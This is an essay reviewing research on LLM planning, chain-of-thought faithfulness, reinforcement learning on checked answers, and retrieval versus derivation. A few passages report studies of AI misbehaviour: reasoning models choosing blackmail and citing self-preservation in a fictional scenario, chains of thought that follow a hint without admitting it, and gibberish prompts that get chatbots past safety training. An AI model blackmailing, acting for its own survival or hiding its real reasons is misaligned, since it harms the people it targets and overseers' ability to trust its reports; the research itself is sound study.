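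2 × (blocks in the way) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

One problem has 50 blocks, and the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks are above b3 and three are above b16. Moving each of these ten blocks out of the way takes two actions, and moving b3 onto b16 takes two more, for a total of 22.

The results are more modest than the abstract's claim that the model tracks the shortest possible length with "near-perfect precision". In the series of problems with more and more goal blocks, about 58 per cent of the model's plans were valid, and it found a shortest plan for only 21 per cent of the problems. When two goal blocks started in each stack, the share of shortest plans fell to 10 per cent, and valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

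Gemini 3 Pro solved problems that were too large for LAMA and for a planner that guarantees shortest plans, but these planners had only 60 seconds. The problems are large but require little search, so a short program written for Blocks World could solve every problem in the main series by following the procedure behind the formula.

### A corridor of twenty-five moves

Monti and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with a much simpler task. They drew Sokoban maps as text, each a corridor one square wide with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player can only walk towards the box and push it to the goal, so the answer is the letter for that direction, repeated the right number of times.

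Monti and colleagues tested three reasoning models (DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and a GPT-5 model labelled GPT-5-mini in the results) on corridors from 5 to 100 squares long. Accuracy fell once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and in the longest corridors the models failed almost completely. The researchers suggest there is "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

Their own analysis suggests that the problem is counting instead. If a model has a small chance of miscounting at each square, its accuracy falls with the length of the corridor, as in LeCun's formula for accumulating errors. In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini only had to describe the map in PDDL, and an ordinary planner then looked for the solution. This helped only modestly, because the model often gave the planner a corridor of the wrong length.

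The models that Corrêa and colleagues tested wrote valid plans with hundreds of actions. The problems were given as PDDL files, which name every object, so the models did not have to count characters on a map. Twenty-five moves is therefore not a general limit on planning, although the failure matters to anyone who describes a problem by drawing it.

Monti and colleagues compare their results with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on puzzles above a certain complexity and that the models write less reasoning on the hardest ones. Monti and colleagues found a similar collapse, but the models they tested wrote more as the corridors got longer, often repeating the same step until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

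Critics of the Apple paper objected that limits on output length can cause such a collapse. The Tower of Hanoi, one of its puzzles, takes at least 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves with 15 disks. A model with Monti and colleagues' token limit could not list them all, even if it had learned the method perfectly. A collapse in accuracy on puzzles with long answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned the method.

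### One ability that improves and one that does not

An average score on a planning benchmark may hide that the benchmark tests more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) examined how 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters answered 1,040 questions about problems in 13 domains.

The questions asked about individual actions and facts rather than whole plans. Some asked which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others asked which facts can ever become true. For example, no plan can make the hand hold two blocks at once. Others asked for a landmark, a fact that must hold at some point in every valid plan. In the four-block problem, "b4 is clear" is a landmark because the hand cannot move b4 while b1 is on it.

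The researchers then compared statistical models of the answers. The one they chose gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂. The probability of a correct answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The two factors multiply, so being strong in one ability cannot make up for being weak in the other. If the first factor rises from 0.8 to 0.99 while the second stays at 0.1, the chance of a correct answer rises from 8 to only about 10 per cent.

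Huang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning, which covers checking whether an action is possible and working out its result, improved with model size and with a chain of thought. Structural enumeration, which covers working out what can and cannot be reached and what every plan must pass through, hardly improved with either.

The format of the question also affected accuracy. On questions about which actions can ever become possible, models using a chain of thought got 63 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They got only about 3 per cent right when they had to produce the answer themselves.

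To test their interpretation, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of reachable facts. Its accuracy on questions about these facts rose from 57 to 70 per cent. When it had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, mostly because it described the problem to the program incorrectly. But the correct list made almost no difference on landmark questions (54 per cent without it and 52 with it), which are supposed to depend on the same ability, so the division into two abilities may be less clear than the statistics suggest.

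The finding is also compatible with Corrêa and colleagues' results. It comes from a study that did not include the strongest models. Also, a model can find one valid plan without knowing every reachable state, but it needs that knowledge to recognise that no plan exists.

### Impossible goals and broken rules

Corrêa and colleagues gave credit only for valid plans, so their test cannot show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would detect an impossible goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included impossible goals, but they tested two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are older models not trained to reason at length. They described 50 problems in plain English, ten of which had no solution, and a hidden PDDL file determined whether each action was allowed. In one domain, for example, the researchers had removed the only truck from the destination city.

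These models almost always propose a plan, whether or not one exists. The instructions explained how to declare a problem unsolvable, but the models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts (9 per cent) at the impossible problems and in one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones.

On the solvable problems, the best combination of model and prompt succeeded 31 times out of 40. Of the plans that failed, 89 per cent contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. The models did worse when they acted step by step, with a best score of 40 per cent. They could have requested the current state before every action or made a complete plan first, but they checked the state before only 7 per cent of their actions. Acting without checking made failure more likely because one illegal action ended the attempt.

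Such mistakes can have more to do with applying rules than with searching for a plan. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) asked DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, to find paths between two rooms on an 8-by-8 grid. Although the prompt showed where the walls were, 84 per cent of the model's plans went through a wall or off the grid, and none reached the goal.

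Kumar and Cohen then used a simulator to find the first illegal step in each of the model's attempts at 60 practice problems. For each of those squares, they added the correct list of possible moves to the prompt, and success on new problems rose to 89 per cent. Adding complete solutions instead, with ten times as much text, raised it only to 9 per cent. The corrections probably worked partly by showing the model directly where the walls were. But the model's parameters had not changed, so it could already put together a path when given the legal moves in a usable form.

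### What a valid plan shows

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are auto-regressive models, and they were tested without a planner or verifier. If planning means solving formal planning problems, the claim that language models cannot plan is now false. One can still argue that they plan unreliably, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems.

A valid plan doesn't show how the model found it. Corrêa and colleagues report that in Blocks World, Gemini often avoided a hard search by putting every block on the table before building the required stacks. For the four-block problem, this takes eight actions instead of six, but it avoids the trap of putting b1 on b3.

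Bohnet and colleagues found signs of a similar procedure in Gemini 3 Pro. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, however large the problem, as a program would if it worked through the blocks one at a time. In summaries of its reasoning, the model lists the blocks above each goal block and then removes them in order. These summaries leave out much of what the model wrote, so they are incomplete evidence of its method. The model also solved many of the problems when the researchers rewrote them as abstract operations on a graph, though it began to fail at smaller problem sizes.

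Following such a procedure takes more than reproducing stored text, because the model has to track where hundreds of blocks are. But an ordinary planner does more, since it can search for a solution in any domain written in PDDL without knowing a recipe. All eight of Corrêa and colleagues' domains come from a public competition, so the models may have learned a recipe for each one in training, including the four that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not name.

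Newly invented domains would be a better test of general planning ability. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues created two, one about assigning hospital beds and one about balancing server load. The older models did not do systematically worse on them than on the classic domains, but none of these problems needs more than 11 actions.

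## Is the written reasoning of a model deliberation?

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote chains of thought before they gave their plans. Such texts often read like deliberation, with rival ideas, checks and changes of approach. But a model could learn to write this way without using any of it to reach the answer, and the way companies train reasoning models doesn't rule that out.

### Training on checked answers

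*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training on checked answers the dominant way to turn a language model into a reasoning model. This training, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), repeats four steps.

1. The model receives a question with a known answer, or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes several complete attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. They differ because the model samples its tokens.
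3. A verifier checks each final answer and gives a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.

The most common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same question. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it uses the average and the spread of their rewards:

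score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training applies an attempt's score to every token in it. When a successful attempt contains a mistake and a later correction, training makes both more probable. It also rewards a lucky guess that follows nonsensical reasoning as much as a proof.

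The clearest example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose rewards depended only on the answer and the format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company first trained the released model, R1, on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then also rewarded it for keeping to one language. The rewards in this stage still did not depend on whether each step was valid.

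The trained model remains auto-regressive, and the verifier is no longer there when a user asks a question.

### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that the text a model writes before its answer does not show how the model reached that answer. They call this text "intermediate tokens" to avoid words such as "thought". Since training rewards only the answer, they see no reason to expect the steps to be correct or to explain the answer.

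They also criticise the "aha moment" that DeepSeek's researchers reported, in which the model wrote "aha" partway through a solution. They argue that the only difference in the model afterwards is one more token in its context, whereas a person who says "aha" has just understood something. This is a fair point about the word itself, but something made the word probable. The model's layers may have detected a conflict in the earlier text, and it would take an experiment to find out whether they did.

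One alternative explanation is that intermediate tokens work as an addition to the prompt. On this view, training leads the model to produce additions that make a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of them. Strings of gibberish in a prompt, for example, can get chatbots to ignore their safety training.

Kambhampati and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model's written reasoning is meaningful, but they say its meaning may be an accident of training on human writing, so users should not rely on it. In one of their group's studies, people who saw a model's reasoning or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

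### Mazes with irrelevant reasoning

The group's main evidence comes from small models that solve mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used records of A*, a standard search algorithm, as the intermediate text because they needed text that a program could check. Checking R1's pages of ordinary language this way is practically impossible.

A* keeps an open list of squares to explore and a closed list of squares it has finished with. It always takes the open square with the lowest value of

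f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), part of the record might be:

```
create 1 4 c1 c2
close 1 4 c1 c2
create 2 4 c2 c1
```

The first line puts square (1, 4) on the open list, with g = 1 and h = 2. The second moves it to the closed list, and the third adds its neighbour (2, 4).

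The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. Every training example contained a maze, the A* record (the "trace") and the shortest path. A program checked the models' traces by replaying them line by line and updating the two lists. It rejected a trace that, for example, entered a wall or closed a square missing from the open list. It also rejected a trace that led to a different path from the one in the answer.

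For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the same mazes and paths but paired each maze with the trace of a different maze. The table shows how often the models found a path to the goal in 1,000 new mazes of each kind.

| Training mazes | Text before the path | Same kind of maze | Caves made by a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct traces | 79.9% | 0% |
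| Without loops | Other mazes' traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| With loops | Other mazes' traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on traces from other mazes never wrote a valid trace, yet they found more paths in every row of this comparison. Mixing correct traces with traces from other mazes in the training data lowered accuracy, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness.

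Models trained on correct traces did not always write valid ones either. When such a model found a path in the kind of maze it had trained on, its trace was valid 97.7 per cent of the time if the maze had no loops and 81.1 per cent if it did. In another test, on problems longer than any in training, only about half the correct paths had a valid trace.

The researchers then trained the models further on checked answers. For the model that had learned correct traces on mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. On mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98 per cent, so rewarding answers doesn't always make the written steps worse.

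A long trace did not mean that the problem was hard. A model trained on mazes without loops solved only 5 of 100 grids where the start and goal were in open space, and it often wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

A trace of another maze can't guide a search through this one, but writing it gives the model many more passes through its layers, which the model may use to work on the real maze. Some of the advantage may also come from completing the text in the correct format. Across all the test mazes, malformed text was the first error in 36 per cent of responses from the model trained on correct traces without loops, and in 10 per cent from its counterpart trained on swapped traces.

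An experiment in an appendix weakens the conclusion. The researchers took Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the traces written as English sentences.

| Text before the path | Without loops | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Other mazes' traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

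In these results, correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four, although Valmeekam and colleagues call the results largely consistent with the others. In the long corridors, the model trained on correct traces was 21 points more accurate than the one trained without traces, and every correct path it produced came with a valid trace. The content of the text probably helped here. The experiments prove that a model can benefit from writing steps unrelated to its problem, but they don't show that large reasoning models work this way.

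### What happens when a sentence changes

Tests on models that write ordinary language suggest that some sentences in their reasoning matter a great deal. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The study used one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each of ten mathematics problems, selected from those the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time.

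Researchers had a model write the rest of its reasoning 100 times from each sentence. They compared the final answers when the sentence was kept with those when the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier step changed the answer most. Calculations changed it less, perhaps because an earlier plan had already made them almost inevitable.

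One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started by noting that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it began converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. It got 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. It then noted the conflict with 20, rechecked both calculations and found that the first 6 becomes 0110 in binary, where the leading zero doesn't count.

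Bogdan and colleagues also hid one sentence at a time from later tokens. Hiding the sentence that proposed rechecking the first answer had an especially large effect on the sentences that noted and explained the conflict. These results come from only 20 chains of thought, and the two methods agreed only weakly about which sentences influenced which. The researchers call the work preliminary.

In a 2025 study, backtracking sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", improved accuracy. In other studies, researchers deleted or rewrote many sentences with little effect. One explanation for the small effect is that models replace what is missing. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that a deleted idea often reappears later in the chain, so they resampled the text until the idea stayed out completely.

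They did this with four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which an AI can resort to blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were hard to remove, and removing them had a relatively large effect. Sentences about the AI's own survival took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had almost no effect. Self-preservation appeared as a reason in the written reasoning, but it does not seem to have driven the decision.

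Another of their experiments shows how a chain of thought can influence an answer without stating the real reason for it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For 40 questions, they selected a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of the chain into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The hint had shifted many small choices in the chain, including how often the model reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint.

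A chain of thought can therefore affect the answer without being an accurate account of how the model reached it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two properties of reasoning. Reasoning is causally important if it reflects how the model reached the answer, and verifiable if its steps would lead an independent checker to the same answer. According to the title, rewarding correct answers does not guarantee either property.

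The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. Kambhampati and colleagues object to users treating the text as an explanation, and they explicitly exempt research on how the tokens help the model, such as that of Bogdan and colleagues. But the model's reasoning on the binary-digit problem is hard to describe as a mere addition to the prompt, because the conflict between 20 and 19 mattered because of what the two results meant.

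### New abilities or better odds

Training on checked answers clearly raises scores. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. The paper uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

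An invented example with two problems shows why k matters.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve B. This could be because a set of eight attempts at B contains no correct solution 85 per cent of the time, so training seldom reinforces one.

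Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models (the same models before this training) overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the share of training questions solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

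Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 primary-school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers tested this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, did increase the range of problems the small model could solve.

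They limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more training would change the result. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* points to one obstacle, that rewards are especially rare in subjects or styles of reasoning that are new to the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that the right sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its base model. A curriculum could help because early successes on easier problems give the training something to reinforce.

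Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts, although the 128 to 1,024 attempts they use are far too few for that. A user who needs one answer and has no way to verify it gains a great deal when the success rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent.

The finding is also a problem for LeCun's position. If the base model could already write valid solutions, it learned to do so mostly from next-token training. Some of its long solutions already included reflection on earlier steps, and reinforcement learning then made such solutions more frequent.

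### Alternatives, evaluation and revision

Deliberation requires a model to do more than write "let me check". A useful test is whether removing the check would change the answer.

On the binary-digit problem, the model produced two different answers by different methods, which meets the requirement for alternatives. It evaluated them by rechecking the arithmetic and explaining why they differed, and it revised its choice from 20 to 19 before it answered. The intervention at the thirteenth sentence gives good evidence that trying a second method changed the outcome. The evidence that the later checks mattered is weaker, because the model had already calculated 19 by then.

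A maze trace contains the same three elements: the open list holds alternatives, g + h ranks them, and the search moves to another branch when a better square is available. When a model writes such a trace for a maze other than the one it was given, it describes deliberation without deliberating about its own problem. Even when the trace is valid, the answer may not follow from it. In 8 per cent of responses from the model trained on correct traces without loops, the first error was that the path in the answer differed from the path the trace had found.

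A reasoning model may also answer correctly without deliberating. Kambhampati and colleagues describe training on answers checked by a verifier as building the verifier's judgements into the model's parameters. On this account, alternatives are compared during training, and the finished model may simply start with the approach that succeeded there.

LeCun argues that a chain of thought is only a search among token sequences for the one that sounds best, with no prediction of what an action would do to the world. By this standard, even a model that generates, evaluates and revises alternatives is not planning.

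His objection is weak for arithmetic, where the task is to work with symbols and a second calculation tests whether the first was right, not how it sounds. It is also weaker for Blocks World, where a model can write down exactly where every block is after each move. It is stronger for a task such as carrying a full tray through a crowded room, because much of what could go wrong is hard to put into words.

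## Do models retrieve their answers or work them out?

Kambhampati claims that language models answer every kind of question, not only planning problems, by approximate retrieval. A correct answer doesn't show whether he is right, because the model may have worked it out or may have written something close to an answer in its training text.

### A table too large to store

Kambhampati bases the claim on his comparison with n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of earlier ones. The simplest n-gram model is a table with a row for every possible context, showing how often each word came next.

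In *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, Kambhampati calculates how big this table would be for the first ChatGPT. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and contexts of 3,000 words, it would need 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with more than 14,000 digits. Nearly all the rows would be empty, since the same sequence of 3,000 words almost never occurs twice.

A language model replaces the table with a function that has about 175 billion parameters. That is far too few for each row to have its own, so similar contexts share them. Sharing lets the model give sensible probabilities for contexts that weren't in its training data, but it also loses detail from the training data, so the model isn't guaranteed to reproduce its training text exactly. Kambhampati attributes both the creativity of these models and their made-up content to this compression.

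The argument shows that a model can't store the table, but not what the function computes instead. For example, a table of all the sums of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, and the most compact way to reproduce it is a short program that adds, which derives every answer exactly. Compression could therefore lead to either approximate retrieval or derivation, depending on what the model learns in training.

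### One question, four methods

Suppose the question is to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

| Method | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Database lookup | The stored answer if there is a record for exactly this question, otherwise nothing |
| Search engine | Existing pages that resemble the question, unchanged |
| Approximate retrieval | A likely continuation, which may match no stored text |
| Derivation | 328 × 7 = 2,296, then 2,296 ÷ 5 = 459.2, then 459.2 + 31 = 490.2 |

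In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. It answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2. When they asked it to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, it correctly answered 622.4. The second calculation is no easier, but it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the web is full of examples.

Some shortcuts involve neither retrieving an answer nor working it out. Kambhampati imagines a program trained on a huge number of random 3-SAT problems to predict whether a problem has a solution. It could learn that problems with many conditions per variable usually have no solution. It would then be right most of the time without looking for a solution or remembering an old one.

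### What would count against retrieval

Kambhampati points out that the web contains many conclusions as well as the facts they follow from, so a model could have retrieved almost any correct answer. Like his claim about planning, the thesis that models retrieve their answers is testable only if it predicts which questions a model will get wrong.

If a model retrieves, its accuracy should depend on how common the task and the answer are in its training text. If it derives, accuracy should depend on the number and difficulty of the steps. Three kinds of observation would therefore count against retrieval:

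- similar accuracy on common and rare versions of a task that need the same steps;
- correct answers to problems for which the training text cannot plausibly contain an answer;
- evidence that the training documents behind an answer teach the method and do not contain the answer.

Disguised planning problems help test whether a model retrieves its answers or works them out. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but at most one when they were disguised. In a later test on a different set of problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped only a little.

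A slightly lower score on rare versions of a problem than on common ones would be weak evidence that a model retrieves its answers, because people also make more mistakes in an unfamiliar notation, even when they know the method. A drop to almost zero is much harder to explain if the model works its answers out.

### Rare versions of common tasks

McCoy and colleagues predicted from how language models are trained that the models would do better on common tasks and on questions whose correct answer is a probable piece of text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy on a common and a rare version of five of these tasks.

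| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" to words | 39% | The same with "-uv" | 13% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Decode a message with every letter shifted by 1 | 82% | The same with a shift of 2 | 2% |

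The cipher is the most convincing case. GPT-4 scored 76 per cent with a shift of 3, which many texts describe because Julius Caesar used it. A shift of 2 cannot be harder than both 1 and 3. The sorting task also has a useful control. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. When GPT-4 sorted numbers, it scored 82 per cent in ascending and 80 per cent in descending order.

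Some of the errors also look like retrieval. GPT-4 decoded one message, written with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4's answer is good English and opens similarly, but the rest has little to do with the coded message.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model scored 100 per cent on first letters and 99.9 per cent on second letters. GPT-4 had scored 3 per cent on second letters. This is the first kind of observation that should count against retrieval.

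Familiarity still had an effect on o1-preview. When every word in a list began with "i", which made sorting harder, the model was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also wrote far more tokens for tasks that used second letters than for those that used first letters, although it got nearly all of both kinds right.

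Retrieval is no longer the best explanation for these results. McCoy and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is that the chain of thought is itself generated text, so a model can follow the right procedure and still slip towards a familiar word. Kambhampati argues that models take constant time per token and so guess as quickly at hard questions as at easy ones, but o1-preview generally used more tokens, and so took longer, on questions that were harder for it.

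### Arithmetic in other bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In one, models added two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches 9, so 27 + 36 is 64. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with a chain of thought.

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
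| No worked examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 usually understood the instruction. When asked for the number after a given one, it was right at least 90 per cent of the time in every base. Its results fit retrieval, because it did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer.

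The second row is harder to explain that way. Base 9 and base 10 give the same sum only when nothing has to be carried, so a model that only recalled base-10 sums could not reach 88 per cent. Sixteen examples are also far too few to supply the answers, but they seem to have helped GPT-4 apply a method it already partly had.

GPT-4 also did worse on altered versions of other tasks. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5 per cent of short Python programs, but only 24.8 per cent when list positions started at 1 instead of 0. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent when the premises contradicted common sense. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, partly because models that did well on the ordinary tasks also tended to do well on the altered ones.

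*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of eight newer open reasoning models. Each model had 32 attempts at each addition and multiplication problem, in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits. All eight solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. Base-7 multiplication was much harder. In 33 of 80 combinations of model and number length, more than half the problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so this contrast doesn't measure the effect of an unfamiliar base.

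DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiplied six-digit numbers in base 7 correctly on 14 per cent of first attempts, and solved 84 per cent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. There are about ten billion such pairs of numbers, and each product has 11 or 12 digits. The model could not plausibly have memorised the answers or guessed them by luck, so it must have calculated them, though not reliably.

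Misleading wording may still cause models to get simple sums wrong. *Semantic Deception* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 worked out that it had to add 34,825 and 6,071, but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. This is a single case, which the researchers tried through ChatGPT.

### Irrelevant details and reversed facts

Researchers have also used school mathematics to separate a problem's logic from its wording. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned questions from a popular set of primary-school problems into templates, then changed the names and numbers. Models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, although the steps needed to solve the problems stayed the same.

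The models' accuracy fell much further, by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added a detail that had no bearing on the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. This is consistent with retrieval, because textbook problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't use. But pupils make similar mistakes, and o1-preview was less affected than most of the other models.

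In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time. When the questions were reversed, giving the parent and asking for the celebrity, it was correct 33 per cent of the time. Models that the researchers fine-tuned on invented facts stated in one direction could not answer questions in the other.

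A database can look up the same record by either name, and anyone who can reason can infer "B is A's child" from "A is B's mother". Models can also make this inference when the sentence is in the prompt. But if they learned the sentence in training, they often can't recall A when given B, probably because training a model to write B after A does little to make it write A after B.

The reversal curse is therefore good evidence that models store facts as one-way completions. It is much less informative about calculation, where the numbers are in the prompt. A reasoning model could also work around the curse by listing likely sons in its chain of thought and recalling each one's mother. It would then have derived the answer through a series of retrievals.

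### Tracing answers to training documents

All these tests use right and wrong answers to infer how a model reached them. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined the training text itself in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted for more in training. With these estimates, they ranked documents totalling 2.5 billion tokens by their influence on two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

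For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and the answers to different questions depended on largely different documents. For simple mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type, even though the numbers differed. Many of these documents showed how to do such a calculation with a formula or code.

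This is the third kind of evidence against retrieval, and it also explains why the thesis seems right for facts. However, the documents were a small sample of the training data, so an answer could have been elsewhere in it. The calculations were also simple, and influence functions give only approximate estimates. A defender of the thesis could reply that the model retrieves the procedure. Even if it does, it still has to carry out the procedure on new numbers, which is what derivation means in the arithmetic example.

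### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no known answer to retrieve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has a FrontierMath set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved two of the 68 within a fixed budget.

Two solutions are enough to refute the claim that models can only return answers people have already written down. The 66 failures don't support that claim, because mathematicians had not solved those problems either, but they do show that success at this level was still unusual on this test.

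Even a new proof can come largely from retrieval, because the model may have combined published techniques that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. Some problems listed as open also turn out to have a forgotten solution in an old paper, so someone has to search the literature as well as check the proof. A laboratory's announcement about its own model is weaker evidence until outside mathematicians or a proof-checking program have confirmed the result, especially if the laboratory doesn't say how many problems the model attempted.

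### How far pattern matching can go

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching precisely enough to show where it should fail. Suppose a learner sees that asking which river runs through "the capital of France" gets the same answer as asking which river runs through "the city with the Louvre". It can then treat the two phrases as interchangeable. If it later learns who the mayor of the capital of France is, it can name the mayor of the city with the Louvre without having seen that question.

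The coverage of a training set is everything a learner can reach from the training examples through such swaps. A pure pattern matcher can answer new questions inside the coverage but can only guess at those outside it.

To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on questions made of three symbols. The first two determined a hidden intermediate value, and that value and the third symbol determined the answer. The rules were random tables, with no arithmetic or other regularity. With 50 symbols there are 125,000 possible questions, and the researchers trained one model on 10,000 of them. Its accuracy on questions outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long it trained. It learned a swap inside the coverage sooner when more examples supported it.

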